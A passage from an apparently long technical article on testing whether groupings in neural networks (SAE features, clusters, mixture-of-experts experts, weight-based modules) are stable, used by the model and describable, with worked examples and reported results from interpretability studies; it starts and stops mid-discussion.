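For each pair of items, we report the share of runs that put them in the same group. These co-membership frequencies keep information that a single partition loses. In the eight-item example, items 1, 2 and 3 are together in both runs, and so are 6, 7 and 8. Items 4 and 5 each switch trios between runs. With more runs, the frequencies would show two stable trios and two items whose place is uncertain, which is more useful than an ARI of 0.125.

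For points on a circle, how often two points share a cluster falls steadily with the distance between them. Points 90 degrees apart share a cluster in half of the runs, and points on opposite sides never do. These frequencies therefore show the circular structure, which a single partition doesn't. They don't show that the split in the bell curve is false, because it looks stable except near the middle, so we still need to compare the frequencies with those from a null model.

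For SAEs, the equivalent measure is how often each feature reappears across separately trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, though the method requires training several SAEs first.

A reappearance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to match features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of overlap, ranging from the average similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart to the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. A loose rule can pair features that have little in common. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a feature for medical topics matched one for mathematical expressions and code, with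 a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

We can also repeat the analysis at several resolutions, by varying the number of clusters or the size of the SAE, and report which groups persist. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, about 73% of the features in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, and the share was nearly identical for a second seed. Similar shares don't show that the same features persisted with both seeds, so a researcher whose argument depends on one feature still has to check that feature.

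## Does the system itself use the grouping?

A grouping can reappear in every run and beat every null model, yet play no part in what the network computes. Repeated runs and null models help show that a pattern is present in the activations. To find out whether the network depends on the pattern, we have to change the pattern and see what happens to the output.

### Decodable and used

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. Its activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model gives the same output as the original on every input. Yet a probe could read gender from the neuron perfectly, and clustering sentences by its activation would give the same two tight clusters every time. Gender is therefore decodable from the neuron, but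 the model doesn't use the neuron for anything.

Trained networks hold plenty of information that a given task doesn't need, even though nobody adds such neurons to real models. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs to represent whether the subject is singular or plural. Its activations may also separate the same sentences by gender, because the model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she". So anyone who claims that a model uses a group should say what it uses the group for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that probes detect what a network encodes, not what it uses. It lists a distinct kind of failure in which researchers treat decodable information as evidence of what the network computes.

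### From a grouping to a prediction

Suppose we cluster a model's units and find a group of 20 that seems to handle dates. We should derive the group and its label from some of the texts and test them on the rest. Some units will be in the group because of quirks in the texts used to form it, and testing on the same texts would count those quirks as evidence for the group.

Before intervening, we write down a specific prediction, such as that removing the group will raise the loss on dates more than on other tokens. It isn't enough to predict that the output will change, because removing almost any 20 active units does some damage. We then remove the group while the model reads texts from another part of the data, and calculate

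specific effect = ΔL(dates) − ΔL(other tokens)

where ΔL is the rise in loss.

Finally, we repeat the removal with random sets of 20 units from the same layer, matched for how often and how strongly they are active. Hod and colleagues matched their random sets for size when they disabled clusters of neurons. We also match for activity because removing units that are nearly always at zero changes almost nothing, and removing the busiest units would probably harm any task. If our group has a larger specific effect than each of 199 matched sets, the p-value is 0.005.

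### What three interventions can establish

Ablation removes a group's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average.

Activation patching replaces a group's activations with those from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", storing one component's activations, and inserting them when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important for recalling where landmarks are.

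An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. One algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable that records whether to carry a one. In an example from *Parasite Features*, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. We copy the group that supposedly holds the carry from the second sum into the first. If the group does hold the carry, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

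| Intervention | What a successful prediction supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model relies on the group for this behaviour | What information the group carries |
| Activation patching | The group's state can carry the difference between two inputs to the output | What else the group carries |
| Interchange over many pairs of inputs | The group acts like one variable of an algorithm | Whether another algorithm fits equally well |

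To test a group as a whole, we have to intervene on all its members together, because the model may still work when either of two units is removed but fail when both are. We should also test the members separately, because a single unit may produce the entire effect.

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, can require a grouping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions even if we don't know where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A constructive abstraction adds this information by dividing the network's variables into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for the rest.

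### Enriched features under ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies a similar procedure to single SAE features. The researchers trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, at layers 4 and 8, and two on Pythia-410M, at layers 8 and 16. Each SAE had 6,144 or 8,192 features, with 32 active at a time, and explained 93–99% of the variance. They split 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAEs, 20% for assigning each feature a concept and 20% for the interventions.

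A feature's concept was simply the next token that became most enriched when the feature was active:

enrichment = P(next token is C | feature is active) / P(next token is C)

A feature met the criterion if its enrichment was above 4. The researchers considered only concepts that occurred at least 60 times, to avoid inflated ratios from very rare tokens.

For each SAE, they also made four null features: a random direction, the most enriched feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the original direction with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. The criterion rejected all 16. As the researchers admit, this was an easy test, because no null scored above 1.2, while the most enriched features scored between 137 and 187.

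They then selected the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream. Ablation supported a feature if the loss on its concept rose and

[ΔL(concept) − ΔL(other tokens)] / standard error > 1.96

Each feature had three controls from the same layer, with similar activity but different concepts. The researchers tested these controls on the selected feature's concept. They dropped 191 of the 600 features because their concepts were too rare in the final split, and four more for lack of a suitable control. A single concept, the "send" in "Townsend", accounted for 118 of the 191. It was common in one article and absent from the final split.

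| SAE | Features tested | Share of enriched features supported | Share of matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is 0.29 to 0.58, so enrichment is clearly informative about what a feature does. But more than half of the features failed the ablation test, even though they were the most enriched and the criterion had rejected every null.

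Either many of these features lack the proposed role, or the ablation test misses real effects. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers also ablated positive controls, which are directions that should affect the concept. The control for each feature was the direction in activation space that most increases the model's score for the concept token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these controls but supported only 40% of the enriched features, so low sensitivity seems unlikely to explain most of the failures there. However, real features may have weaker effects than directions chosen for their influence. The 90% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same score to decide which models had valid positive controls.

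In Pythia-410M, the positive controls often failed. At layer 8, ablating them harmed the concept less than it harmed other tokens in 93% of cases, so we can't say how many real effects the test misses in that model.

The result also depends on the intervention. Activating features where they were normally silent supported 65% of the 405 features, though the researchers ran no matched controls for this test. For 30% of the features, neither intervention provided support.

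The researchers fixed their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls. That run gave 0.46 against 0.07. They then changed several parts of the analysis, including the data splits and the definition of a concept, so the final figures don't come from the original plan, although the two runs agree well. The experiment also ablated one feature at a time, so it can't show whether groups of features work together.

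### Backup pathways

An ablation can fail to reveal a role that a group has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate for the part that researchers removed. Makelov and colleagues note that some of these backup components become active only after the ablation.

Suppose groups A and B can each produce the right answer alone. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both ruins it. An analyst who tests one group at a time would dismiss both. This error depends partly on the grouping, because if the clustering algorithm had put A and B into one group, removing that group would have revealed their role.

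An ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a group is unused until someone has checked whether other components take over when the group is removed. We can check by removing groups in pairs, but 50 groups form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. It may be more practical to look for components whose activity changes after an ablation and then remove those as well.

### Effects that the patch creates

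Patching can make the opposite mistake and find a role that doesn't exist. This can happen when researchers patch only one direction in a layer's activations. If a and b are the activations on two inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b along v gives

b + [(a − b) · v] v

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov and colleagues show that the resulting direction can combine one that has no effect on the model's output with one that is normally dormant.

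*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example. The states a and b for two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, with a − b = (1, 0), but later layers use only the second. Replacing b with a therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, instead adds (½, ½) to b. This changes the second coordinate, and so the output, even though that coordinate is the same for both inputs when the model runs normally.

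Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that contributes very little to this task. They expect the problem to be common in the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward layers, because these units affect the rest of the model only through one weight matrix, and many directions have no effect on that matrix's output. They think patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. They found a direction there for the same information, and it passed further tests.

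In a 2024 reply, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it in *Parasite Features*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so this alone doesn't make a representation an illusion. The two-coordinate example shows this if we change it so that later layers read the sum of the coordinates. The difference between the inputs, (1, 0), equals (½, ½) + (½, −½), and later layers ignore the second part because its coordinates add up to zero. The representation is still genuine, and copying the whole state now changes the output by 1.

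The reply seems right on this point, but whole-state patching still distinguishes the two examples, since it has no effect in the first. In principle, zero effect could also mean that two real effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because the cancellation would have to happen in every feed-forward layer between two components that pass a feature from one to the other.

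Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned direction with whole-state patching. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on a film-review task. Just before the output, patching a direction learned by DAS changed the answer about three times as much as copying the whole state did. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match a target effect instead of maximizing it. A larger effect than the whole state's is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses the learned direction.

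### How much freedom the map may have

DAS usually rotates the activation space to find directions that match an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) also allowed nonlinear maps. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some such map matches the two. Their assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do and select a state that gives the right answer, so the match can come from the map's computation rather than the network's.

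They also showed this in practice with the task of deciding who receives the mango. Pythia models with random weights can't do this task at all, but with a flexible map they matched an algorithm for it with 100% interchange accuracy. The maps worked on held-out sentences, so an ordinary test split didn't expose the problem. But accuracy was low in a further experiment where the test sentences contained only names absent from training.

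Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the quality of their match roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, therefore restores some content to the claim, if the model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitive but say they can't formally justify it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences.

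Requiring a map to be linear doesn't fully prevent the analyst from imposing a grouping. *Parasite Features* trained a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, to make masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones "are". No competent model of English chooses verbs by gender, but interventions with this map strongly affected Pythia-1B's choice of verb. The map had linked a direction that separates sentences by gender to another that controls the verb.

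The same kind of map appeared to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. The model hardly seems to need these two dimensions for addition, although a backup pathway could be compensating for their loss. Ablation is therefore a useful check on any successful interchange.

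The strictest option is to train no map. We fix groups of units or SAE features on one data split, then copy their activations directly on another. Because the groups are already fixed, we can't adjust them to produce the desired result, as we can with a direction trained by DAS. However, we may miss variables that the network spreads across several groups. In the 2025 experiments on small networks, matching variables to sets of individual units generally gave the lowest interchange accuracy, even though the researchers had chosen the units to fit the algorithm.

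## Can people say what a grouping does without reading meaning into it?

An intervention can show that a model uses a group of units, but a person still has to describe what the group does. People can find a theme in almost any set of examples, so a plausible description may be wrong.

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 passages. We may call it a shipwreck unit because we remember the three passages about shipwrecks better than the dull ones. We may read only the ten passages with the highest activations, although the unit also contributes to the model's output on the other 4,990. Or we may choose a label like "descriptive writing", which fits these passages but also most others. In each case we choose the label after seeing the passages, so its fit is little evidence that the label is right, just as a gap between two clusters is little evidence that they are distinct when we used the same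 data to form them.

### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four collections through BERT. For each unit in a sample, they read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently given the unit a misleading name.

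The researchers then labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a unit, a random direction in activation space or a random draw. Two people looked at each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
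| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

At least one person found a pattern in about half of the random sets. The patterns in the top sentences were stronger, but random directions produced them as often as units did. So these patterns are not evidence that an individual unit has a special meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours with a common subject, and these neighbours differ between datasets. Outliers also contribute to the illusion. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 of the 768 units, though the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

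Some units did have a more general meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. This happened for 23–30% of unit–word pairs in any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far above chance. However, the top ten sentences are a poor way to find such units. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units tied to predicting one token may avoid the illusion, especially when researchers test them on varied text, but accepts that it could still occur.

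### A test for labels

A good label lets someone predict which new texts belong to the group. To test this, we split the texts into two parts. We write the label using examples from the first part that cover the whole range of activations, and we don't edit it after that. We then shuffle members and non-members from the second part and ask a judge, either a person or a language model, to identify the members using the label, without seeing the activations.

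Some of the non-members should be near misses, which share an obvious property with the members. If a group responds to years, as in "in 1984", near misses would include "1,984 tickets" and "room 1984". A common score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of accepted items that are members, and recall is the share of members that the judge accepts. The table gives invented results for three labels, each tested on 20 members and 20 non-members of either kind.

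| Label | Members accepted | Ordinary non-members accepted | Near misses accepted | F1 with ordinary non-members | F1 with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Years" | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "Numbers" | 20 | 2 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| "Informative text" | 20 | 14 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The label "numbers" does as well as the correct label when the non-members are ordinary passages, because few of those contain numbers. Near misses that contain numbers show that the label is too broad.

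We should also score the group with labels written for other groups. "Informative text" would score about as well on almost any group, so it doesn't describe this one in particular. With 20 groups and uninformative labels, a group's own label will beat the other 19 only about one time in 20.

The score itself needs checking, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes missing-label and extra-label tests as sanity checks. F1 also depends on what share of the test items are members. A judge who accepts every item scores 0.67 when half are members and 0.26 when 15% are.

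A label that passes the test describes the group's inputs, but it may not reflect anything the network learned, because labels for random networks can also score well.

### How a mixture-of-experts model divides its work

Many recent language models contain groups set by their designers, so nobody has to infer which parts belong together. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, designers replace the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router selects a few experts and adds up their weighted outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses 4 of 32 experts in each layer. Designers fix the number and size of the experts, but training determines which tokens go to which expert, so only the division of labour is emergent.

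A typical router is linear. If h is the token's activation vector at that point, or hidden state, the router computes a score for each expert:

g = Ph

Each row of P belongs to one expert, and the router selects the experts with the highest scores. For two hidden states h and h′,

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h − h′‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, and the router will usually choose the same experts unless some scores are nearly tied.

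Hidden states with similar scores can still be far apart. Suppose two experts have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The hidden state (2, 1, 0) gives them scores of 2 and 1. The nearby state (1.9, 1.1, 0) gives similar scores, but the distant state (2, 1, 50) gives the same scores as the first, because both rows have a zero in the third coordinate.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a tighter bound based on the directions in which the data vary most. They checked the pattern in the middle layer of five pretrained models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. They say in the abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results support only sufficiency.

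They also compared web texts with mathematical texts. Pairs of texts from different sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source, and texts with less similar states tended to use less similar experts. This explains why experts can look like subject specialists when researchers compare whole datasets.

Training can also make the router ignore what tokens have in common. Designers often add a penalty for using experts unequally. Suppose each hidden state is h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ varies between them. The scores are then Pμ + Pξ. If Pμ is larger for some experts, it raises their scores for every token, which the penalty discourages. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified penalty and small scores, that training on the penalty alone makes Pμ nearly equal for all experts. Pμ then doesn't affect their ranking, so the router sorts tokens only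 by ξ. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in two models trained without the penalty. The differences in ξ need not match the subjects a reader would notice.

### Same question, different experts

If experts specialised in subjects or methods, we might expect solutions to the same problem to use the same experts. Wang and colleagues took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths questions and compared which experts they activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one.

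Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as solutions to different questions by the same model. Two solutions to the same question by the same model overlapped considerably more.

An overlap of 60% means little by itself, because two texts that each used a random three-quarters of the experts would be expected to overlap by about 0.75/(2 − 0.75), or 60%. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and it suggests that the writer matters about as much as the question. But each comparison changed only the writer or only the question. If pairs that differed in both overlapped much less, the question would matter even when the writer changes. The result is therefore good evidence that expert use doesn't depend on the question alone, but weaker evidence that it has no understandable pattern.

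Another experiment shows how the choice of examples can mislead. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading the prompt. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 experts in each of the last two layers that were busiest on a single handwritten paragraph, the loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included the model's responses. They suspect that the later layers are already preparing the model's standard opening for its answers. Anyone who labelled experts from prompts alone would think the other 20 in each layer did very little.

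### Experts with readable outputs

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report experts that people can name. Their model has eight layers with 1,024 tiny experts each. Every expert is "rank-1", which means that it reads one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction:

output = u × s(d · h)

Here d is the direction it reads, u is the direction it writes, and s is a simple nonlinear function. The router gives each expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose positions are closest in direction to the token's.

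The researchers named each expert from the ten words whose probability its output direction raises most. One list included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another included "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". They inspected the lists for all 8,192 experts by hand and judged about 15% to have a single clear meaning. A further 65% were moderately mixed, 12% mostly handled very common tokens and fragments, and 8% seemed to read one concept and write another.

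Ternovtsii and Bilak call rank-1 experts monosemantic (having one meaning) "by construction". The construction only guarantees that each expert has one output direction, which can promote several unrelated words. Their own count suggests it usually does. Their lists of promoted words also include only the top ones, and they report no blind comparison with random directions, which in BERT looked just as meaningful as units did.

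The interventions are stronger evidence for some of the names. Blocking one "temporal" expert lowered the probability of time-related words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking a "geographic" expert lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%. But blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words like "moreover" had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

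Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because the researchers didn't match the random experts for activity, and most of the 1,024 experts in a layer are inactive on any given token.

In a more specific test, rewriting the geographic expert's output direction lowered the probability of place words by 45.8% and left control prompts unchanged. Moving tokens towards the temporal expert's position raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. However, moving a token changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so this effect can't be credited to one expert. The model has at most 84 million weights and learned only from Wikipedia text, so larger models may behave differently.

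### Experts with several unrelated jobs

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64 experts per layer. They propose that an expert serves many narrow features from unrelated subjects, which they call superposed specialisation.

A linear router allows this easily. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, h = Σ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. If p is an expert's row in the router, the expert's score is

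p · h = Σ zᵢ(p · dᵢ)

Any feature whose direction points partly along p raises the score, so one such feature might respond to injuries and another to electrical parts. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert with little interference because they are rarely active together. The penalty for uneven use may also encourage sharing, because when a training batch covers only a few subjects, using all the experts equally means spreading each subject across many of them.

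To test this, the researchers estimated which SAE features most affected each expert's selection and took the top 20 for each expert. They had a language model describe them, then sorted the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. Features spread at random over 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6 on average (50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰]).

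Lasy and colleagues contrast their results with the single cluster they would expect from an expert with one coherent subject. That is a very strict standard, since a medical expert's features could reasonably fall into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. The count also depends on the SAE and the total number of clusters. Still, 11 clusters for 20 features is too many for most one-subject labels.

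The researchers then wrote a description of each expert from its top 45 features. For each feature, a language model saw texts where the router selected the expert, and near misses where the feature was active but the router did not select the expert. A second language model used the description to judge new passages, 15 with the expert and 85 without. Here are the average F1 scores:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
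|---|---|---|
| *RouterInterp* descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Accepting every passage would score 0.26, so the descriptions carry information, but they are far from complete. In one version of the gpt-oss-20b test, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. For an expert with these values, the description would fit about 10 of its 15 passages, but also about 11 of the 85 that don't belong to it.

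In a small blind check, two people agreed on about 81% of 150 judgements, and people agreed with the language model on about 86%, so the automatic judge seems reasonable. The test could be harder, though. Its non-members were random passages that didn't activate the expert, rather than near misses like those the first model used to write the descriptions. The researchers also didn't try each description on other experts. We therefore don't know how many descriptions would pass the full test for labels.

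### Why the studies disagree

The type of router probably has little effect on whether the model can be steered. Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered a version of their model that used an ordinary linear router, raising the probability of place words by up to 293%. Their geometric router made suitable experts easier to find, but it wasn't necessary for controlling the output.

The number and size of the experts probably matter more. A layer with 32 experts has to handle far more than 32 narrow topics, so each expert must handle several. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with many more experts had more interpretable routing. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that, across 12 models, single units inside experts tended to identify concepts better when the model used a smaller share of its experts on each token.

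That comparison somewhat favours MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best expert in any layer and tested it only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Making experts small also doesn't ensure that each has one clear theme, since most of the rank-1 experts still had mixed word lists.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the studies describe and how they test their descriptions. Wang and colleagues compare the experts used across whole texts, Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the words an expert promotes, and Lasy and colleagues describe all the inputs the router sends to an expert. An expert can strongly promote city names on a few tokens and still receive many tokens unrelated to cities.

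Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system. According to Lasy and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. But when Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method (the middle row of the table above) to their two models, it scored only 0.38 and 0.31.

The two tests were very different. In the test by Herbst and colleagues, half of the passages were members, the members came from the expert's strongest examples, and the judge could accept a rough fit. Suppose a label leads a judge to accept 64% of members and 13% of non-members. Its F1 is 0.54 when 15% of the passages are members, but 0.72 when half are. The larger share of members can't explain the whole gap, so the strongest examples and the more lenient judge probably matter too. Labels may also be fairly good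 at describing where an expert has its largest effect, but much worse at describing most of the tokens it handles. None of the studies varies expert size while keeping everything else fixed, so we can't say exactly how much each explanation contributes.

### Groups without a short description

Lasy and colleagues give the example of an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Its description covers words for bruises and other injuries, technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. "Technical and structured writing" alone includes code, mathematics, law and medicine.

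This expert is a real group, because the architecture defines its units and the router determines exactly which tokens it processes. The model also uses it, since the layer adds the expert's output to the residual stream whenever the router selects it. Yet naming it after any one of the four themes would be misleading. Longer descriptions help only slightly. Increasing the number of features per expert from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the descriptions and raised the average score by about 0.03.

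Part of the difficulty seems to be putting the pattern into words. In the same layer, a simple classifier used the active SAE features to predict which experts the router would select, with an F1 of 0.73. The written descriptions scored 0.46. The tests differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the classifier probably uses regularities that the descriptions leave out.

A short name can still be useful if we state its limits. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused requests. We could say these experts contribute to refusals. But if we called them "the refusal experts", a developer might remove them and expect nothing else to change, even though they may also handle chemistry notation or Spanish verbs.

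## Are the neurons of trained networks organised into modules?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers decide which units belong to each expert. Nobody assigns the neurons of an ordinary network to modules, so researchers who want to study the network module by module first have to find the modules. The simplest place to look is the weights, which we can examine without running the network.

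### Dividing a network by its weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents image classifiers as graphs. Each neuron is a node, and two neurons in neighbouring layers share an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image, a node is one filter's output across all positions. Neurons in the same layer share no edges, so they end up in the same cluster mainly because they connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after.

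To score a division into groups X₁, …, Xₖ, Filan and colleagues used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W is the total strength of the edges that leave a group. The group's volume, vol, is the sum of the total edge strengths at each of its neurons. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. For two triangles joined by a single edge, with every edge of strength 1, each triangle has one edge leaving it and a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. If we instead split off a corner with two edges, the n-cut is 2/2 + 2/12, or 1.17. Dividing by volume therefore discourages tiny groups.

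Dividing the n-cut by k, the number of groups, gives the average share of a group's edge strength that crosses its boundary. If we divided a network at random into 12 equal groups, about 11/12 of the edge strength would cross a boundary, so the n-cut would be about 11.

Finding the lowest possible n-cut takes too long on large graphs, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D a matrix with each neuron's total edge strength, dᵢ, on its diagonal. The algorithm finds solutions of

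(D − A)u = λDu

Each solution u assigns one number to every neuron, and its λ equals

λ = Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / Σ dᵢuᵢ²

where the first sum runs over pairs of neurons. λ is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The algorithm takes the k solutions with the smallest λ, uses them as k coordinates for each neuron, and runs k-means on the resulting points.

For the two triangles, the first solution gives every node the same number, so it doesn't help separate them. The second gives 1, 1 and 0.59 to the nodes of one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 to those of the other, with λ ≈ 0.20. These values let k-means separate the triangles easily. But k-means always returns k groups, whether or not the network has any.

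### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They used 12 clusters, with 50 shuffled copies for each small network and 100 for each large one. They also tested the effects of pruning, which here gradually set 90% of the weights to zero, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

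| Network | Trained n-cut | Average shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (a larger convolutional design), CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
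| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |

The fully connected networks were reliably more modular than their shuffled copies, but only slightly. In the pruned networks without dropout, about 74% of a typical cluster's edge strength crosses its boundary, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. All six ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but ResNet-50's was only 1.4% below the shuffled average. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this work, concedes that trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

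The result also depends on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, most of the pruned, fully connected networks beat their shuffles, but with two clusters none did. A very low n-cut isn't always a sign of modules. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the problem went away. This seems reasonable, but it means they had a view of what a real cluster should look like before they measured any.

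### Networks that memorised noise

Training might produce clusters because the images have parts, such as the strokes and loops of a digit, and different neurons learn to handle different parts. In an appendix to *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, the researchers tested this by training the same fully connected design on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks could not learn the labels. With 3,000 images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorised every label. This table compares them with the MNIST networks, all after pruning:

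| Training images | Dropout | Training accuracy | Trained n-cut | Average shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
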